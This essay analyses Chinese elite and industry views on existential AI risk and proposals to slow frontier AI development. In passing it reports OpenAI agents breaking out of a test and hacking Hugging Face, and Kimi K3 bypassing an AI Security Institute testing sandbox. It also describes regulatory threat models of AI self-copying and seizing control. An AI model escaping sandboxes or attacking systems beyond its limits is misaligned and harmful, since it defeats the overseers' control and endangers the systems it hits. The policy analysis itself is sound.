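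The *Global Times* made the commercial case in most detail. Its reporters noted in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic was preparing to go public, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. One analyst suggested that talk of slowing down could make weak revenue growth look like responsible leadership. The reporters also pointed out that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years, which is an odd commitment for a company that wants to slow down. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) collected similar views from trade and telecoms experts.

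| Speaker | Role | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry spokesperson | Fearmongering and confrontation harm global governance of AI | Xinhua |
| Xiang Ligang | Telecoms and technology policy observer | Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down | Stan |
| Zhang Xiaorong | Director of a technology research institute in Beijing | The leaders want to turn a brief lead into lasting barriers | Global Times |
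| Liu Dian | Researcher at Fudan University | Audits and safety tests would burden small rivals more than the leaders | Global Times |
| Ma Jihua | Telecoms expert | Each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running | Qi |

None of these people is a technology executive. Xu did respond to the slowdown call, but he didn't question the Americans' motives in his reported remarks. Writers who present this argument as the view of China's technology leaders therefore attribute to executives what officials, state media and analysts have said. The argument isn't unique to China, since David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also accused the American companies of seeking rules that would protect them.

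Even if the accusation about motives is entirely true, the danger could still be real, just as a company that profits from a vaccine can be right about the disease. OpenAI's agents attacked those systems whether or not Anthropic gains from saying so.

Ma Jihua also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work too, "at a real competitive cost". Six weeks isn't long, and better security is good for business, but the prediction already looks too cynical.

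Xu may be right that only the American companies know how advanced their models are, and motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim. But the stronger Chinese objection is to the terms of a slowdown. A government could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still refuse to slow down alongside a rival that is cutting off its chip supply. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like under those conditions.

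Amodei thinks the chip restrictions help make a slowdown possible. If American companies led by nine months and dropped to half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone in a year and a half. Restricting chips would make the lead last longer, so Washington could more easily accept a slowdown. But Beijing would have less reason to join, because it would be agreeing to stay behind.

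The US and Chinese governments can both believe AI is dangerous and still disagree about slowing down. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts criticise Washington's talk of a race and warn that winning it would not protect anyone from AI's risks.

The commercial argument is hard to reconcile with Xu's. According to Ma Jihua, American companies want a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up, and Qi's article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%. Xu, however, thinks Chinese developers may be too far behind even to perceive the danger. Both could be right if the Americans have much stronger models that they haven't released, since public comparisons would miss those. In that case, the published gap would be a poor measure of how dangerous the most advanced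 models are.

### Gao Wen's exception

Gao Wen argued against slowing down at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, saying, "Development is paramount." Gao is a scientist who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy. He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

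Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. That covers much of what people mean by loss of control, and OpenAI's swarm arguably did exceed its design limits. Gao and Amodei both want restrictions on dangerous systems, but they disagree about whether to slow all of the most advanced work or only the systems that meet a test like Gao's.

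Those systems may be hard to identify in time. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. A cautious regulator would then have to restrict every leading model until it had passed tests, which is close to the pacing that Gao rejects. Waiting until a model had rewritten its goals would follow Robin Li's half-step approach, at the risk that the first failure would not be survivable.

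Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with constant innovation. But aviation regulators certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, so the comparison supports stricter advance rules than Li wants.

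Gong also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. After their September summit, the American and Chinese governments had announced a channel for notifying each other of such incidents. Gong wanted them to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. If they did, Chinese developers could learn about the dangers American companies encounter without first building equally powerful models.

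## How much these statements count against claims of Chinese concern

Writers who doubt that China worries about existential AI risk quote Lee, Li and Xu, while their opponents quote Chinese scientists and Communist Party journals. The two sides are often arguing about different claims.

| Claim | What would refute it | Do the executives' statements bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: some prominent people in China take existential AI risk seriously | Evidence that the people usually cited don't believe in the risk, or aren't prominent | No |
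| Elites: most senior officials, scientists and executives in China take it seriously | A representative survey in which most of them don't | Slightly |
| Limits: Chinese companies would accept limits on AI because of it | Companies resisting limits that bind their rivals equally, or obeying them only for unrelated reasons | Yes, though mainly on limits that Americans proposed |

Sceptical executives don't refute the claim about individuals, however many of them there are. Their views are some evidence against the claim about elites, because executives belong to the elite. They matter most for the claim about limits, because executives would have to implement those limits.

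### Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin

Some Chinese experts do worry about existential risk from AI. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum on July 4, 2026 that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction "has always existed", according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026). He said this was because nobody has found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses.

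Zeng added that nobody can build an AI system that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them. That conclusion goes too far, since people rely on surgeons and pilots without such proof. But he clearly takes the risk of extinction seriously.

In early 2026, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* published an interview (人民日报, 2026) in which Zeng doubted that training on human feedback, a standard way of shaping a model's behaviour, would work on superintelligence. He said he would rather slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than risk a danger from which humanity could not recover. The headline of the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), continues "Better slow than sorry". The interview is evidence against the view that the Chinese press prints only enthusiasm about AI.

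Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu under Robin Li. Zhang had left for Tsinghua University by then, so he wasn't speaking for Baidu. But his signature shows that someone who has helped run a large Chinese AI company can think reducing this risk deserves the same priority as preventing nuclear war.

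In October 2023, Zhang helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. The group has met five times, twice in China.

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

*Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal, so its articles are better evidence of official thinking than a professor's speech. In an article on global AI governance published there on November 16, 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals people don't expect and even threaten human survival.

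According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpret the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as "intelligence burst". The choice of translation makes little difference to the warning, because Qing spells out the danger in the same sentence.

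It is harder to tell whether the article signals a change of policy. jacquesthibs notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. The warning is one sentence long and follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then argues for stronger international governance and criticises unnamed countries for export controls that split the AI supply chain. A reader could agree with almost all of the article and still think extinction very unlikely.

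Other writers in the Party press had a different emphasis. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, another Party magazine, that AI is a tool of production, not a "digital life form". Yang warned that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to "strategic misjudgment". In July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

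Outside the Party's theory journals, Yu Yongjie (2026) argued in *Beijing Youth Daily* that Chinese society is much more optimistic about AI than the West because people trust the state to correct any force that harms the public. Yu offered no polling to support this. But if many Chinese officials share that confidence, they could accept everything Qing wrote about runaway AI and still feel fairly calm.

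### Official preparations

Government documents are better evidence than essays, because regulators have addressed the subject repeatedly over several years and have begun to ask things of Chinese companies. A Reuters report in The Straits Times traces the sequence. In September 2024, a framework issued under China's cyberspace regulator said that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI might compete for control after a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

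*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports the latest framework's warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

By then the regulator and other agencies had issued guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The listed risks include "operational loss of control", poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. A company could follow these guidelines by treating a runaway agent as a dangerous product fault, without taking any view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

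Chinese officials think loss of control is serious enough to plan for, but that doesn't mean they think it will probably happen. Governments can plan for disasters they consider unlikely, such as a major earthquake. CNA (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders assess new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If this is right, Chinese officials may respond strongly to incidents but weakly to predictions. In that case, the claim about elites holds if it means that they see loss of control as a possibility to guard against, but the evidence doesn't show that most of them treat extinction as a leading concern.

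### The leaders of the laboratories

Lee, Li and Xu are famous, but they aren't the obvious people to ask about China's most advanced models. Lee's 01.AI now helps traditional companies adopt AI, and Xu's Huawei is better known for chips and telecoms equipment. When Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a summit on frontier AI in January 2026, the keynote speakers included Zhipu founder Tang Jie, Moonshot head Yang Zhilin, and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

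The open talk of recursive self-improvement at Zhipu and Tencent fits a wider pattern. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help.

This undercuts Lee's remark that Chinese companies exist more to make money than to win AGI. It doesn't show that their leaders are afraid, because wanting a machine to improve itself is the opposite of warning about it.

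Chinese scientists may also picture self-improvement differently from Silicon Valley, which tends to imagine software rapidly writing better software. Many Chinese researchers expect general intelligence to need contact with the physical world, for instance through robots, as Zilan Qian argues in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Interacting with the physical world and building factories both take time, so people would have longer to notice something going wrong. A researcher who expects this could be both ambitious about self-improvement and relaxed about its dangers. But people would not have that extra time if software alone turned out to be enough.

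Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics gave Thompson a more practical explanation. He said Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can borrow the results of the Americans' hard work on alignment and security. A laboratory that does little about loss of control therefore doesn't necessarily think the risk is imaginary. The plan is risky, because American companies may keep their best safety methods secret, and the closer a follower gets to the leader, the less finished safety work there is to borrow. The problem has also already reached Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox that the UK's AI Security Institute was using to test it.

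### Industry pledges and work on misuse

Baidu, Huawei and 15 other companies signed voluntary safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China in December 2024. They promised measures such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, but didn't agree to stop development at any level of capability. Simply calling Li and Xu "dismissers" leaves out that the companies they speak for have formally accepted some responsibility for AI safety.

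Chinese academics have written a great deal about misuse. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published a collection of papers on terrorists and criminal gangs using advanced AI. A month later, Zhang Ya-Qin and other participants in the safety dialogues met in London and signed a statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

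Misuse of AI is one route to extinction, so work on preventing it is relevant. Work on biological misuse is better evidence than work on hacking that Chinese elites take existential risk seriously, because an engineered pandemic could conceivably kill nearly everyone, whereas most cyberattacks could not. But a person can support all of this work and still agree with Lee's old view that superintelligence is too remote to worry about.

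### The executives as witnesses

Thorbecke cites Bloomberg Intelligence's count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, so China has many AI executives besides these three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign journalists might quote 100 of them. If each had only a 5% chance of dismissing existential risk, a thorough search would still have an 88% chance of finding at least three who did. If each had a 50% chance, finding three would be practically certain. Finding three sceptics therefore barely helps to show whether scepticism is rare or normal in China.

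The same limitation applies to collections of worried quotations, such as MIRI's. An anonymous survey of Chinese executives who weren't chosen for their opinions would be better evidence than either collection. Even the count of three sceptics is generous, since Xu granted that the danger may be real.

Much of the evidence also comes from remarks to foreigners. Li made some of his best-known remarks in Paris and to TIME, and Lee gave his early forecasts to the Council on Foreign Relations and American interviewers. An executive who wants foreign customers, investors or partners has reason to sound reassuring. But Lee discussed Hinton's worry about runaway AI, and how to constrain it, with a Chinese television host. One conversation can't show that Lee is franker at home, but the English-language record may make Chinese executives look more uniformly untroubled than they are.

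Their businesses also give them reasons to favour speed. Baidu sells AI services, and Huawei would sell more chips if Chinese developers took Xu's advice to hurry. Amodei has a financial interest too, since Anthropic plans to go public. Readers who discount either man's views for self-interest should discount the other's as well, though self-interest doesn't make either of them wrong.

Li's position also fits state policy closely. "AI Plus", which Sheehan calls China's biggest AI policy of recent years, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, research and other fields, and Li talks about AI in much the same way. A July 2026 commentary on *Qiushi*'s website praised the campaign and said that stability without speed is stagnation, which is close to Li's warning about failing to innovate, but the same sentence also called speed without stability reckless.

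Li may be sincere. Baidu makes money when other industries adopt AI, and he gave the speech about stagnation in 2023, before the government launched the campaign. But when a Chinese executive agrees with Beijing, listeners learn little about his private beliefs, because he would have good reason to say the same thing even if he disagreed.

Expressions of concern can be strategic too. Zhong Yan described how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, then blamed America's market-led approach to governance. Qing's warning about human survival supports a case against American export controls and for international institutions in which China would have more influence. A government can also gain diplomatically by looking more responsible than its rival.

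Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Zeng's call for a slower pace runs against the national enthusiasm for AI, although the same interview places special responsibility on developed countries, which suits Beijing. Rules that burden Chinese companies are harder to explain as a performance for foreigners. But they are still ambiguous, because Beijing likes to control powerful technologies whether or not it fears extinction.

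The United States has sceptical executives too, and few people would take their remarks as evidence that Americans don't worry about AI. Fang Shimin (2026), a Chinese science writer, notes that Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both think the danger is exaggerated and oppose slowing down. Even after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the head of that company compared AI developers who warn about AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming.

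The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI while building the technology, whereas the reported remarks of Liang and the leaders of Zhipu and Tencent are mostly about developing it. This contrast is better evidence against broad concern in Chinese industry than anything Lee said in 2018.

### Would companies accept limits?

Thompson often hears people argue that America must slow AI down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. Quotations from Xu and Li seem to support the claim that China won't.

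But Xu was responding to an American proposal that came with demands for tighter chip controls, and Li was talking about rules in general. In the reported remarks, neither was asked whether his company would obey a limit that applied equally to American companies and that inspectors could verify. Someone who refuses to accept limits alone may still agree to limits that bind everyone. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to continue if it expects the other to.

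The decision to limit AI also wouldn't be mainly up to the executives. If Beijing ordered a limit, Baidu and Huawei would have to comply even if their leaders dismissed the risk of extinction, in which case it would be false to say they accepted the limit "because of" that risk. An executive who feared extinction could slow down only one company if Beijing refused to act. The executives' beliefs matter mostly because they affect what advice the executives give officials and how faithfully they would carry out a rule they disliked.

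Beijing has shown some willingness to restrict particular systems but very little willingness to slow AI as a whole. The agent guidelines restrict what companies may build, while Zhong and Qing both want safety measures to accompany rapid development. Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments, though Reuters notes that China, unlike Anthropic, hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. The claim about limits would look much stronger if regulators held back a leading Chinese model because they feared losing control of it, and its developer accepted the delay while American rivals went ahead.
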